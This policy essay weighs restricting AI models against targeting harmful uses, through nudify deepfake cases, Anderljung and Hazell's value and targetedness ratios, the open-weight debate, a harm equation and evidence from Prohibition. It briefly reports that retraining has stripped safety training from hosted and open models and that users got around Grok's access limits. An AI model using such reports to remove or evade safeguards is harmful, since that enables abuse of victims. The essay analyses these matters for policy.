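# Restricting AI Models or Targeting Harmful Uses, Judged by Public Health Evidence

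## The two kinds of control and how they are tested

People misuse artificial intelligence (AI) to commit fraud, make fake sexual images of real people, carry out routine hacking and do other deliberate harm. Governments and companies can fight this misuse with two kinds of control. A supply control limits who can obtain a tool, for instance through a ban, a licence, restricted access to an AI model, or removal from the sites that host it. A use control targets the harmful act or its consequences, whatever tool the person used. Public health authorities have tried both for about a century on alcohol, drugs and dangerous products, and researchers have measured many of the results, but the evidence for AI is limited and covers only a short period.

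### From the training data to the victim

At 17, a New Jersey girl sued the operators of the website ClothOff. Her lawsuit, which the news outlet Indicator covered, claims that in 2023 a classmate turned an Instagram photo of her at the beach into a fake nude. ClothOff is a nudify tool, meaning an app, website or bot that makes fake nude images of real people from ordinary photographs. According to the radio station New Jersey 101.5, pupils also made such images of other girls at the school and shared them on Snapchat.

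Many people and companies play a part before such an image reaches a classmate's phone. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) sorts the technologies behind this kind of abuse into 11 categories, from training data to payment processors. Merging some of these categories and adding the people involved gives a chain with eight points at which someone could step in.

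Restricting an image model starts with training, when the developer can leave nude images out of the pictures the model learns from. Several developers promised the Biden White House they would do this for certain models, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. The protection is weak if outsiders can retrain the model afterwards. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of nudification on the message board 4chan, found that people can still adapt the open model Wan to sexual content fairly easily, although its makers say they filter such material out of the training data.

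The developer then decides whether to publish the model for download or keep it on company servers. Some victims' lawsuits target this early part of the chain. In *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*, Huo (2026) reported that plaintiffs are suing two model makers, SpaceXAI and Stability AI, over sexually explicit images of them as children.

Of 85 nudify websites in an audit that Ding and colleagues cite, 62 relied on Amazon or Cloudflare for hosting or content delivery, and both companies can drop sites they serve. The classmate also had to hear of the tool. The New Jersey complaint includes a ClothOff advertisement from TikTok, and advertising platforms, search engines and app stores can all refuse to carry such a product. ClothOff also charges for extras such as pornographic poses, and card companies can refuse to process its payments.

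Other controls target the act itself. New Jersey has since made it a crime to make or distribute such an image, with a possible prison term and a fine of up to $30,000. Schools can also act. Parents in Pennsylvania are suing a private school, alleging that it did nothing while boys made hundreds of fake images of at least 59 girls, according to Law360's *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students*.

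Once the image exists, platforms can stop its spread. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act gives public platforms 48 hours to remove an image after someone reports it, and non-profit groups such as StopNCII.org keep databases that help companies recognise known images. The last step is to help the victim. Focal News' *Union County Mothers Speak Out After AI-Generated Nude Images of Their Daughters* (2026) describes a case near Charlotte, North Carolina, where boys face juvenile charges over fake nudes they allegedly made from a softball photo. The girls' mothers say the response of the school and the community left their daughters isolated.

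Acting at one point in the chain can leave the rest unchanged. A juvenile court in Spain sentenced 15 pupils to a year's probation over fake nudes of girls at their school, but Fortune (2024) noted that the tool they had used was still easy to access. Most American state laws also target individuals. Of the 63 that Ding and colleagues read, only five explicitly target technology companies or others that make or host the technology.

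### Where each measure belongs

The New Jersey girl wants the court to order ClothOff off the internet, which would be a supply control. Prosecuting the classmate would be a use control. Two more terms come from public health. A product design mandate requires a product to be made in a less dangerous form while it stays on sale. A law requiring every image generator to refuse to undress a photographed person would be one. Such a mandate changes the tool without restricting who may have it. Harm reduction lowers the damage an activity does without requiring the activity to stop. Matching uploads against a database of known images and counselling the girl are both harm reduction. They help her even if her classmates carry on, and they belong with use controls.

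AI policy researchers divide these controls a little differently. Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, split misuse into three stages: gaining the capability, causing harm with it, and facing the consequences. They argue that measures at the first stage tend to be blunter, since a model that refuses all text about violence is also useless to someone analysing a violent novel. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, separate changing what AI can do and who gets it from adapting society to AI already in circulation. Both schemes group safeguards built into a model with refusals to release it. That grouping is too coarse for reading public health evidence, because taking a product off the market and redesigning it are different policies, each with its own evidence.

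Real laws mix these types of control. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added a ban on nudify tools to the EU's AI Act, in force since 2 December 2026. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reproduces its wording. A company breaks the ban if its system is intended for making intimate images of people without their consent, which is a supply control on one type of app. A company also breaks it if its system makes such images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and lacks adequate safeguards. This amounts to a product design mandate, because a general image generator can stay on sale if its maker builds the safeguards in. Finally, a deployer (an organisation or professional that puts an AI system to use) breaks the ban by using a system for the purpose of making such images, which is a use control. If fake nudes became rarer in Europe next year,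 the total alone would not show which clause caused the decline.

Safeguards inside a company's own service are just as hard to classify. After users of the social network X had the chatbot Grok make thousands of sexualised images, X limited the chatbot to paying subscribers in January 2026. This is a supply control because it limits who can use the chatbot. A filter that blocks requests to undress people is a change of design. Closing the account of someone who has already abused the service is a supply control on one person, triggered by a harmful use. Ding and colleagues recount that, from the start of the subscriber rule, people without a subscription could still reach the image feature through Grok's website and mobile app.

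### Diffuse and catastrophic misuse

Diffuse misuse is misuse by many people who each do limited harm, such as making fake nudes at school. Catastrophic misuse is a single attack that does enormous damage. Anderljung and Hazell mention researchers who used a drug discovery model to find more than 40,000 potential toxins, some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Hacking can be either kind of misuse, since the same skills can be used to steal a password or shut down a power grid.

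The distinction matters for evidence as well as for policy. A measure that prevents half of all fake nudes prevents roughly half the harm, and researchers can observe this by comparing cases before and after the change. They can't do the same for engineered pandemics, which don't occur regularly enough to compare. Findings about alcohol or drugs rest on thousands of separate events, so they can inform judgements about diffuse misuse, but they provide very little evidence about an attack that may happen once or never.

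### Free to copy, but not free to train, run or find

An AI model is a file of numbers, called parameters or weights, set during training. The developer of a hosted model keeps the file on its own servers, and users send requests through a website, an app or a programming interface. The developer can filter those requests, close accounts and fix a weakness for all users at once. Anyone can download, copy, alter and run the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer loses nearly all of these controls. Users can cheaply retrain the model until it no longer refuses anything, and, as Anderljung and Hazell point out, nobody can undo the release. Private files can also leak. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company began offering it to researchers on request.

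A model's ability can also be copied without its file. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, passes on part of the stronger model's ability at lower cost. For example, someone can send a hosted model many questions, save the answers, and train a smaller model to imitate them.

Copying an AI model costs almost nothing. When the model-sharing site Civitai banned models that depict real people in April 2025, users reuploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, another host, according to reporting that Ding and colleagues cite. Unlike a bottle of whisky seized by police, a model deleted from one host can remain available elsewhere.

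The other costs have fallen but not disappeared. Training a capable model from scratch is expensive, though less so each year. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate of at least $4.6 million for the computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, and an offer two years later of the same performance for a tenth of that. Running a model also takes computing power. Many users prefer to visit a website that somebody else pays to run, and that website needs a host and a way to take payments. Users also face a search cost, which is the time, effort and risk of finding a working source. The face-swapping programs of the 2010s required considerable technical skill, whereas a nudify site needs only an uploaded photo. One audit found a route to such sites within the first 20 results on Google, Yahoo and Bing.

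Supply controls on software have to rely on these remaining costs. Their effect depends on substitution, meaning how readily people switch to another product or source when they lose the first.

### How researchers test a measure

Most evidence on bans comes from natural experiments, in which researchers study a change that they did not make and that affected some people or places more than others. In an invented example that shows how the methods differ, a region bans nudify tools, and monthly calls to a victims' helpline fall from 100 to 80 over five months.

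A before-and-after comparison needs only two numbers and attributes the whole drop of 20 to the ban. It cannot separate the ban's effect from the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime, such as the start of the school holidays.

An interrupted time series uses many measurements before and after a change. The researcher fits a line to the months before the ban, extends it, and compares it with what happened. If calls were already falling by two a month, the line predicts 90 after five months, and the researcher attributes only the further drop of 10 to the ban. The method can distinguish a sudden drop from a gradual change in the trend, but it can't separate the ban's effect from that of a scandal in the same month.

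Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in a place without the ban from the change in the place with it. If calls fell from 100 to 80 in the region with the ban and from 90 to 75 in a neighbouring region over the same months, the estimated effect is (80 − 100) − (75 − 90) = −5. This removes influences that affect both regions equally. It assumes that calls in the two regions would have moved in parallel without the ban, which cannot be checked directly. The method is harder to apply to online goods. A nudify site that loses customers in one region may advertise more in the next, which raises calls there and makes the ban look more effective than it was. If a tool disappears worldwide, there is no unaffected region to compare with.

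When no single neighbour is similar enough to the region with the ban, the synthetic control method combines several, for example 60 percent of one and 40 percent of another, choosing the weights so that the mixture tracks that region's past. The gap between the region and the mixture after the ban is the estimated effect. Researchers usually repeat the exercise on places that had no ban. If they find gaps of the same size there, the original gap is weak evidence that the ban had an effect. The method suits policies adopted by a single state or country. It needs a long run of earlier data, and it fails when no mixture matches the region's past.

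A cohort study follows individuals over time. Researchers might track 5,000 pupils for three years and compare those who used a nudify tool with those who did not. Unlike regional totals, this shows the order of events and what happened to each person later. But the two groups probably differed from the start, and researchers can only adjust for the differences they measured.

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the measure. If researchers randomly choose 100 of 200 schools to receive a lesson about fake images, the two groups should be alike on average in everything else, so the lesson explains any later difference larger than chance would produce. Trials work well for measures that researchers can hand out, such as a lesson or a warning message. But governments rarely assign prohibitions at random, and researchers can learn little from a trial in a few hundred schools about how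 sellers would react to a national law.

### Counting deaths and counting deepfakes

All these designs need a reliable count of the harm. Deaths are close to ideal because, in countries with good records, almost every death has a certificate with a date and a place, and a new law does not change what counts as a death. The total is therefore unlikely to be far off, though the stated cause is less reliable because a doctor can overlook a drug.

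Fake images leave no such record, and the victim may never find out. One of three Tennessee teenagers suing over images made with Grok learned of hers from an anonymous Instagram account, according to FindLaw. The New Jersey girl first sued over the use of the tool, partly to find out which of her photos had been fed into it. Her lawyer told Indicator that people then invoked their right against self-incrimination and getting information from anyone became extremely difficult.

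There is not even a settled unit for measuring harm. Ding and colleagues quote a 2026 report of about 600 affected students around the world, and a rate of more than 6,700 images an hour from Grok alone. The first is a count of students in known cases and the second is a rate of image production, so neither can be converted into the other. Fraud is also hard to measure, because most attempts fail and the recipient deletes the message without telling anyone. Even when a scam email is available, it doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote it.

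Policy affects reporting. A new law brings publicity, a helpline and police officers who take complaints seriously, so recorded cases can rise while the true number falls. Researchers often use substitute measures, such as visits to nudify sites. A drop in visits shows that fewer people went to those addresses, but not whether they gave up or found another one.

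## The arguments for each approach and a simple model of harm

People on both sides of the debate usually want both to restrict models and to target harmful uses. Supporters of restriction also ask for better defences, and several of their critics would accept a delay before dangerous models spread. They disagree about which approach to rely on more, in large part because they have different expectations of what misusers will do when a tool becomes unavailable.

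### The case for restricting access

The argument for restriction starts from the claim that AI lets people with little skill do great damage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) give the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. They argue that the attack could have been far worse if AI had guided the cult, which had limited expertise, through designing a pathogen, finding materials and spreading the pathogen.

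Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI helps attackers more than defenders in two fields, biology and critical infrastructure, which makes wider access more worrying there. A pathogen copies itself while scientists are still looking for a treatment. Operators of power grids and water plants often leave known software flaws open for years, because they can't stop the system to install a fix or because the software's maker has gone out of business, and an attacker needs only one such flaw. Hendrycks and colleagues don't extend this to all software, since frequently updated browsers such as Chrome hold up better against attack. They also think technology that favours the defender should spread widely. Their argument therefore covers catastrophic misuse in particular fields, and restricting image generators to prevent fake nudes would need a different justification.

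They conclude that governments should treat AI chips as they treat enriched uranium. Sellers would apply for licences that record who holds each chip, and chips would check their own location and switch off in the wrong country. Developers would guard their model weights against terrorists and disloyal staff. States would agree not to release the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. The authors credit export controls with helping to keep nuclear, chemical and biological catastrophes rare. This precedent is weaker than it looks, because such weapons are also hard to build and few groups want them, and no comparison shows how much each factor contributed.

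Restriction has a cost even where it works, because the same model serves honest users. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, offer a way to weigh the two. They multiply a value ratio by a targetedness ratio:

Value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average benefit of a use)

Targetedness ratio = (share of misuses the measure hits ÷ share of legitimate uses it hits) × (average effect on those misuses ÷ average effect on those uses)

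If the product is above 1, the measure prevents more harm than the benefit it destroys. Suppose an image generator has one misuse for every 100 legitimate uses, and each misuse does 50 times as much harm as a legitimate use does good. The value ratio is 0.5. Withdrawing the generator stops all uses equally, so the targetedness ratio is 1 and the product is 0.5, which means withdrawal destroys twice as much benefit as the harm it prevents. A filter that blocks 60% of misuses and 3% of legitimate uses has a targetedness ratio of 20, which raises the product to 10. If each misuse instead did 1,000 times as much harm as a legitimate use does good, the product for withdrawal would also be 10, even though its targetedness ratio would still be 1.

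This is why Anderljung and Hazell support limits on capabilities when the possible harm is very large, when later measures are inadequate, or when someone finds a well-targeted way to impose the limit. Their example of a tool that does more harm than good at any scale is the nudify app DeepNude. Nearly every use of such an app is a misuse, so shutting it down hardly affects honest users. General image generators are a harder case. Anderljung and Hazell note that a filter on users' requests can miss a request for an image of a dead horse if the user describes the horse as lying in red liquid, and can block one for a swimmer doing the breast stroke. They expected such filters to block many more innocent requests than harmful ones.

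Some restrictions also make later measures work better. If people can reach a model only through its developer's servers, the developer can keep records and mark the model's outputs invisibly. A social network can then recognise a fake image, and the police can trace it to an account. Honest users notice very little of this. If the model's weights are open, anyone who downloads them can usually switch the marking off.

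This became a public dispute in July 2026. A Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, had come close to matching the leading American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, and American officials were considering restrictions. Amodei, the CEO of the AI company Anthropic, rejected a ban on open weights in a statement that Anthropic published. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that a rule against American businesses using Chinese models would do nothing about attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. In Anderljung and Hazell's terms, such a rule would have a targetedness ratio close to zero.

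Amodei also asked for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He wants the chip and distillation measures mainly because he fears that an authoritarian state could gain permanent military superiority. He expects chip controls to help against misuse only indirectly, by making it harder to train models beyond the reach of American law. Testing is his main answer to misuse, though he concedes that it would have to be global and include China to be effective. Regulators would also have to decide what happens to models that fail before testing could restrict any of them.

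Critics suspect a commercial motive. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned of regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the largest companies from competitors in the name of safety, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* recounts. Amodei replies that he opposes a ban on Chinese models even though it would have sheltered Anthropic from competition. This answers the charge about the ban but not about distillation, where stricter rules would hold back companies that learn from Anthropic's models. The other side has commercial interests too. Nvidia, whose chief executive promoted the industry's letter in favour of open weights, sells the chips people use to run them.

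A more serious objection, which Gomes (2026) makes in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, is that people who lose access without getting a supervised alternative move to places where nobody can watch them. Gomes's evidence includes a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% suspected or knew that employees were using AI tools their organisation had prohibited. Both show that some people get around controls, but not how often the controls fail. A leader counts towards the 69% even if the prohibition stopped nine employees in ten, and the value of the smuggled chips is hard to interpret without knowing how many more buyers wanted and couldn't get.

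Gomes also objects that hosting a model does not prevent customers from removing its safeguards. Researchers removed the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own retraining service, using ten examples and spending less than 20 cents. But a company that hosts retraining can inspect the examples customers upload and close their accounts, which a developer cannot do after publishing a model's weights.

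### The case for targeting uses

Falling costs also make restriction harder. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes between controlling the most advanced models and controlling a fixed level of ability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. The most advanced models keep getting more expensive to train, so only a few companies can build them and governments can watch those companies, but a fixed ability gets cheaper every year. Toner asks the reader to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Controls would become more intrusive and less effective. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching everyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

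The number of developers has already grown. Bernardi and colleagues report that 29 organisations had by 2024 trained 56 models with more computing power than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020.

Toner's alternative is to prepare for misuse during what she calls an adaptation buffer, the period between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability. Governments and companies then know what misusers will soon be able to do, and can help water companies secure their systems, build disease monitoring and stockpile protective equipment. Toner doesn't oppose all restriction, and supports limited efforts to lengthen the buffer. She also thinks it is valuable that developers keep their most advanced models private for months or years before open equivalents appear.

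This brings Toner closer to Hendrycks and colleagues than her title suggests. She takes them to want access prevented indefinitely, but they write that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution" and that it gives policymakers time to make society more resilient. They still disagree about means. Hendrycks and colleagues want a system that tracks every advanced chip. Toner thinks chip controls may work against someone building a data centre with hundreds of thousands of processors, but are useless for stopping a terrorist who needs eight in a basement.

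Bernardi and colleagues divide the ways society can prepare into avoidance, defence and remedy. For example, when fraudsters use AI to write convincing emails to a company's staff, avoidance makes the attempt harder or riskier, such as by hiding staff contact details or prosecuting offenders. Defence lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds, through training, warnings on suspicious emails, and rules that let only a few employees open sensitive files. Remedy limits the damage if the attempt succeeds, for instance by compensating people who lost money.

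Such measures act later, when more facts are available, so they avoid some of the bluntness that Anderljung and Hazell see in limits on the model. A request to a language model for a friendly email about an overdue invoice doesn't show whether it came from a fraudster or an accountant. A bank has much more evidence for judging whether fraud is involved when a customer sends their savings to an account opened the day before.

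AI Resilience's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* compares acting on the consequences of AI with road safety. Road deaths began to fall around 1970, even though the number of vehicles kept growing and nobody had made cars slower. The comparison only partly supports this approach, because although speed limits and drink-driving laws targeted dangerous behaviour, seat belts, airbags and crumple zones changed the product itself.

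Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the broadest case for resilience, their word for a society's ability to absorb and adapt to harm, in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). In a later guide in their newsletter of the same name, they explain that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when a company develops it, so there are many places to act between a new ability and its effects on society. They add that they had presented resilience mainly as a response to catastrophe and should have said more clearly that it also matters for diffuse harm.

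*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) objects to nonproliferation mainly because it relies on a single chokepoint, which makes it brittle. Hendrycks and colleagues would dispute that there is only one, since they propose layers of control over chips, weights and the behaviour of deployed models, so that one layer catches what another lets through. But the layers don't fail independently. Once somebody publishes the weights of a dangerous model, the security around the original file and the refusals built into the hosted version no longer help. Only control over the chips is left, and it is of little use if the model runs on an ordinary computer.

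Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that governments which neglect resilience now may later feel forced into harsher and less effective restrictions. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan called resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They look beyond nonproliferation because they expect highly capable models to stay widely available. Restriction becomes more attractive if that expectation is wrong. Even if it is right, they still have to show that institutions can adapt in time, and they say that human and organisational change is slow.

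Microsoft's industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August, makes a different argument, that open weights themselves help defenders. The signatories concede that nobody can recall a released model and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of similar ability to find weaknesses and rehearse attacks, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They also want the law to distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful copying of closed models.

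The signatories' security argument fits hacking best, because the person who finds a flaw can also fix it. It applies less well to fake photographs, because a girl shown in one gains nothing from downloading the tool that made it. Amodei agrees with the signatories about competition and customer control, but he disputes that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He says developers should test each model before release to find out whether it does.

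He thinks attackers may have the greatest advantage in biology. A sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, he writes, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines. If he is right, the argument for adaptation has to deal with defences that arrive too late. If a defence takes four years to build and the dangerous ability becomes widely available after one, society is exposed for three years. Delaying the spread by a year or starting on the defence a year earlier would cut the exposure to two.

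Supporters of adaptation can partly answer this. Governments can start now on masks, disease monitoring and drugs that work against many viruses, because none of these depends on knowing which virus an attacker will choose. Toner wrote in 2025 that models able to help novices make known pathogens were close enough for that work to begin. Companies that make DNA or chemicals to order can also refuse suspicious customers, and Anderljung and Hazell think such controls on physical materials probably matter more against new toxins than controls on AI do. Defenses would still lag if AI advanced quickly. Amodei says distillation alone can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier, and governments can't build vaccine factories that fast. Toner herself says she doesn't like society's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years. The strongest version of her argument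 therefore includes a delay for catastrophic biology.

### A model of harm

A simple equation makes these disagreements easier to compare:

Harm = would-be misusers × share with a working tool × attempts each × chance of success × loss per success

Each measure acts mainly on one factor.

| Factor | What lowers it | Type of control |
|---|---|---|
| Would-be misusers | Criminal penalties, lessons in schools | Use control |
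| Share with a working tool | Bans, licences, withheld weights, chip controls, closed accounts | Supply control |
| Attempts each | Limits on requests built into a tool; fees or identity checks for new social media accounts | Product design mandate (if the law requires the limit); use control |
| Chance of success | Refusals built into a model; spam filters, software fixes, staff training | Product design mandate (if the law requires the refusals); use control |
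| Loss per success | Removal of images, refunds, backup power, help for victims | Use control, mostly harm reduction |

DNA screening is hard to classify because it restricts the supply of a material rather than of the AI tool. In this equation, it therefore lowers the chance of success.

In a hypothetical example, 10,000 people misuse a tool, and each does one unit of harm a year. A ban cuts off 8,000 of them (80%), but 6,000 of those (75%) find a substitute. Including the 2,000 people the ban didn't reach, 8,000 still have a tool. If each of them does as much harm as before, total harm falls by only 20%, even though the ban cut off 80% of the people misusing the tool.

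But the substitute may be worse. A person who loses a hosted chatbot with safeguards may turn to an open-weight model with none. Suppose the open-weight model does 30% more harm per use and, for simplicity, that all the remaining misusers switch to it. The total is 8,000 × 1.3 = 10,400, so harm rises by 4% even though a fifth of the misusers have given up. If the 2,000 people the ban missed stay with the old tool, the total is 9,800 and harm falls by 2%, so whether this ban reduces harm depends on small changes in the assumptions.

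The rate of substitution matters most. If 25% of the people cut off find another tool, 4,000 misusers are left, and harm falls by 48% even with the worse substitute. Someone who expects that rate will favour the ban, and someone who expects 75% will oppose it, even if they have the same values.

A defence that lowers the chance of success by 20%, whatever tool people use, reduces harm from 10,000 to 8,000 on its own. Combined with the ban, it leaves harm at 10,400 × 0.8 = 8,320, which is worse than the defence alone because the ban in this example increased harm. With the lower rate of substitution, the ban and the defence together reduce harm to 5,200 × 0.8 = 4,160, which is lower than with either alone. Adding a ban to the defence therefore helps only if the ban itself reduces harm. The defence also prevents fewer units of harm after a successful ban, 1,040 instead of 2,000, because there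 are fewer attempts left to stop.

The equation treats all misusers as alike, but they differ. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 cause half of all the harm, and all of these heavy users find equally good substitutes. The 2,000 people who give up then all come from the other 9,000, who cause the other half, so harm falls by about 11% instead of 20%. For this reason, counting users tends to overstate how much a ban reduces harm.

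Defences have a similar weakness. A fraudster whose emails succeed 20% less often can send 25% more of them, which leaves the number of successful scams unchanged. This is more likely when each attempt costs little. A scam that requires hours of conversation with each victim is expensive to scale up when people do the talking, but a cheap language model can hold those conversations instead.

For catastrophic misuse, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is a more useful measure than an average. With 1,000 capable attackers, each with a 1% chance of success, at least one success is almost certain. A restriction that cuts the number to 200 lowers the chance only to about 87%. With 100 attackers, cutting the number to 20 lowers the chance from 63% to 18%. The same 80% reduction helps much more when there are fewer attackers to begin with, so the case for restricting dangerous biology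 is strongest while few people could carry out an attack even with help. Delaying the spread of a capability also helps here, because no attacker can use it until it spreads.

### How enforcement raises prices

A ban might reduce the number of people who have a tool by raising its price. Gary Becker, Kevin Murphy and Michael Grossman modeled this effect for drugs in *The Market for Illegal Goods* (2006). In their model, enforcement reduces consumption by raising sellers' costs, which sellers pass on to buyers, rather than by removing drugs from the street, since sellers replace what they lose.

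An invented example shows how seizures can raise prices. A dealer buys packets for $8 each and, ignoring other costs, breaks even by selling them for $8. Police then begin to seize one packet in ten, and each seizure costs the dealer another $10 in penalties. For every ten packets, the dealer now pays $80 for stock and $10 in penalties, and has nine left to sell. To break even, the dealer must charge $10 a packet, 25% more than before.

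The effect of a price rise from $8 to $10 a packet depends on how buyers respond. At $8, they buy 100 packets a week and spend $800. If every 1% rise in price cuts purchases by 0.5%, they buy 12.5% less but spend $875, so more money flows through the illegal trade. If every 1% rise cuts purchases by 1.5%, they buy 37.5% less and spend only $625. Becker and colleagues conclude that the less buyers respond to price, the more it costs society to reduce consumption further by enforcement. Where neither buyers nor sellers respond much, a ban is not worth enforcing unless society would be better off without the good altogether.

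That condition separates AI tools much as Anderljung and Hazell's value ratio does, since society would lose a lot if a general language model disappeared but nothing if a nudify app did. Becker and colleagues also found that a tax on a legal good can reduce consumption more than the best affordable enforcement of a ban, even if some sellers go underground to avoid the tax. This is partly because a tax raises money while enforcement spends it. Similar reasoning applies to Gomes's supervised alternatives, because a legal source with conditions attached keeps many users away from the illegal one.

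### What changes when copies are free

Unlike a dealer, someone who uploads a model for others to download pays nothing for another copy and loses nothing that costs money to replace when a website deletes the file. Only the risk of punishment could still raise the price, and a $10,000 fine spread over 100,000 downloads adds ten cents to each. A volunteer who uploads anonymously charges nothing, so there is no price to raise. A ban on copying a model that is already public should therefore have almost no effect through price.

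The supply of a released model also cannot run out. Suppose that 20 websites hold a model and each has a 90% chance of deleting it. If the sites decide independently, the chance that all 20 copies disappear is only 12%, and anyone with a private copy can then upload it again. Before release, the developer holds every copy, so withholding the weights controls the entire supply until somebody steals them, distils the model or trains an equally capable one. Restriction should therefore be much more effective before release than after it, and its main effect should be to delay access.

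Chips remain an exception because each one costs money to make, a seized chip is lost to the smuggler, and smugglers charge for the risk. Enforcement against chip smuggling should therefore raise prices, much as drug enforcement does, with the same uncertainty about how buyers respond.

Even when people can copy a tool for free, they still have to find it. A pupil who would have clicked on the first nudify site in their search results may not bother to read forums and install software, though a determined offender will. Removing tools from hosts and search engines should therefore reduce casual misuse more than persistent misuse, and the number of users more than the amount of harm. The effect should fade as people pass on instructions.

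Running costs also remain, and cutting a nudify website off from its host, advertising or card payments raises them in the way Becker and colleagues describe. Bans should work better against hosted services than against files, and better against models that need a lot of computing power than against small ones that run on a laptop. This advantage shrinks as computing gets cheaper. Gomes cites an estimate that the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

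Illegal services can get software more easily than they can earn customers' trust. Someone looking for such a service can't easily tell a working one from a site that steals card details or blackmails its customers, and can't complain to the authorities after being cheated. A familiar name solves this problem. Closing a well-known service should therefore disrupt the market more than closing several obscure ones of the same combined size, at least until a successor has earned a reputation.

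AI users can end up with a more dangerous model when they switch from a hosted one that refuses some requests to an open one that refuses none. Some economists argue that bans make drugs stronger because concentrated products are easier to smuggle. That argument doesn't apply directly to AI models, because files have no physical bulk.

A bank's fraud checks or a software fix work equally well however many copies of a model people make. But when a model is cheap to run, misusers can make up for failures with more attempts. Defences that depend on something AI can't copy should withstand this best. A fraudster with a free language model still needs a bank account to receive the money, and a propagandist needs social media accounts that look real, which is why Anderljung and Hazell mention identity checks and small subscription fees as ways to limit automated campaigns.

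## Bans and shortages of alcohol and illegal drugs

Supply controls ought to work better on alcohol and drugs than on software, because someone has to make every dose and deliver it to the buyer. Governments have cut these supplies many times by banning a product or blocking a single chemical, and researchers have tracked what happened to prices, consumption and deaths. Some of the cuts were large, but most faded once sellers found another source.

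### American Prohibition

The United States banned the making, selling and transporting of alcohol in January 1920 and repealed the ban in December 1933. Drinking remained legal, so the ban targeted supply almost entirely. Illegal sales weren't recorded, so researchers infer alcohol consumption from arrests for drunkenness and deaths from cirrhosis, the liver scarring that often follows years of heavy drinking.

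American death rates from cirrhosis were at their highest early in the twentieth century and fell steeply when Prohibition began, according to *The Epidemiology of Alcoholic Liver Disease* (Mann, Smart and Govoni, 2003). After repeal they rose until around 1970, when they were close to the levels of the century's first decade. At first glance, this pattern suggests that Prohibition clearly succeeded in reducing cirrhosis deaths.

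But some of the fall in cirrhosis deaths came before 1920, when many states had already banned alcohol and the federal government had begun to restrict it. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) used death rates from each state to separate the effects of these measures from that of the constitutional ban. It found that state bans made hardly any difference and that the early federal measures may have contributed to the fall before 1920, probably alongside other causes. It estimated that the constitutional ban reduced cirrhosis deaths by about 10 to 20%. This effect is harder to establish than that of the state bans, because the constitutional ban applied everywhere at once and left no state without a ban for comparison. States had adopted their own bans in different years, so they could be compared with states that had not yet done so, although some drinkers bought alcohol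 across state borders.

Cirrhosis also develops slowly, so deaths in any one year depend on how much people drank over several earlier years. Mann and colleagues report that British cirrhosis deaths from 1931 to 1958 seemed to move in the opposite direction from drinking until a researcher spread the effect of each year's drinking over the following years. If Americans drank more as the 1920s went on, some of the resulting deaths came after repeal, so the cirrhosis figures make the ban look more effective than it was.

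Estimates suggest that drinking fell to about 30% of its earlier level at the start of Prohibition, then recovered to 60 or 70% within several years. It hardly changed when alcohol became legal again, and it took roughly another decade to return to its old level. An analysis by the economist Mark Thornton, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, cites a smaller drop, with Americans buying perhaps 20% less alcohol in 1927–30 than in 1911–14. Thornton also points out that drinking had been falling since 1910 and was at its lowest in 1921, during a depression. Some of the early drop may therefore have happened because people had less money.

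Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, concluded that the ban had a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it. One possible explanation is that drinkers didn't care much about the price, and another is that the ban made alcohol more attractive. Miron found some support in the data for a third, that prices didn't rise much because illegal sellers could avoid taxes and regulations cheaply. Bootleggers paid to stay hidden but saved the cost of obeying the law. If these amounts roughly cancelled out, enforcement could not raise prices in the way that Becker and colleagues describe.

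Cirrhosis figures also exclude some of the harm that the ban caused. *From Prohibition to Regulation* recounts that bootleggers sold adulterated and even poisonous alcohol. Some of it was industrial alcohol, which manufacturers had to make undrinkable by adding poisons such as methanol. Deaths from methanol poisoning don't appear in the cirrhosis figures, so the net benefit to health was smaller than those figures suggest.

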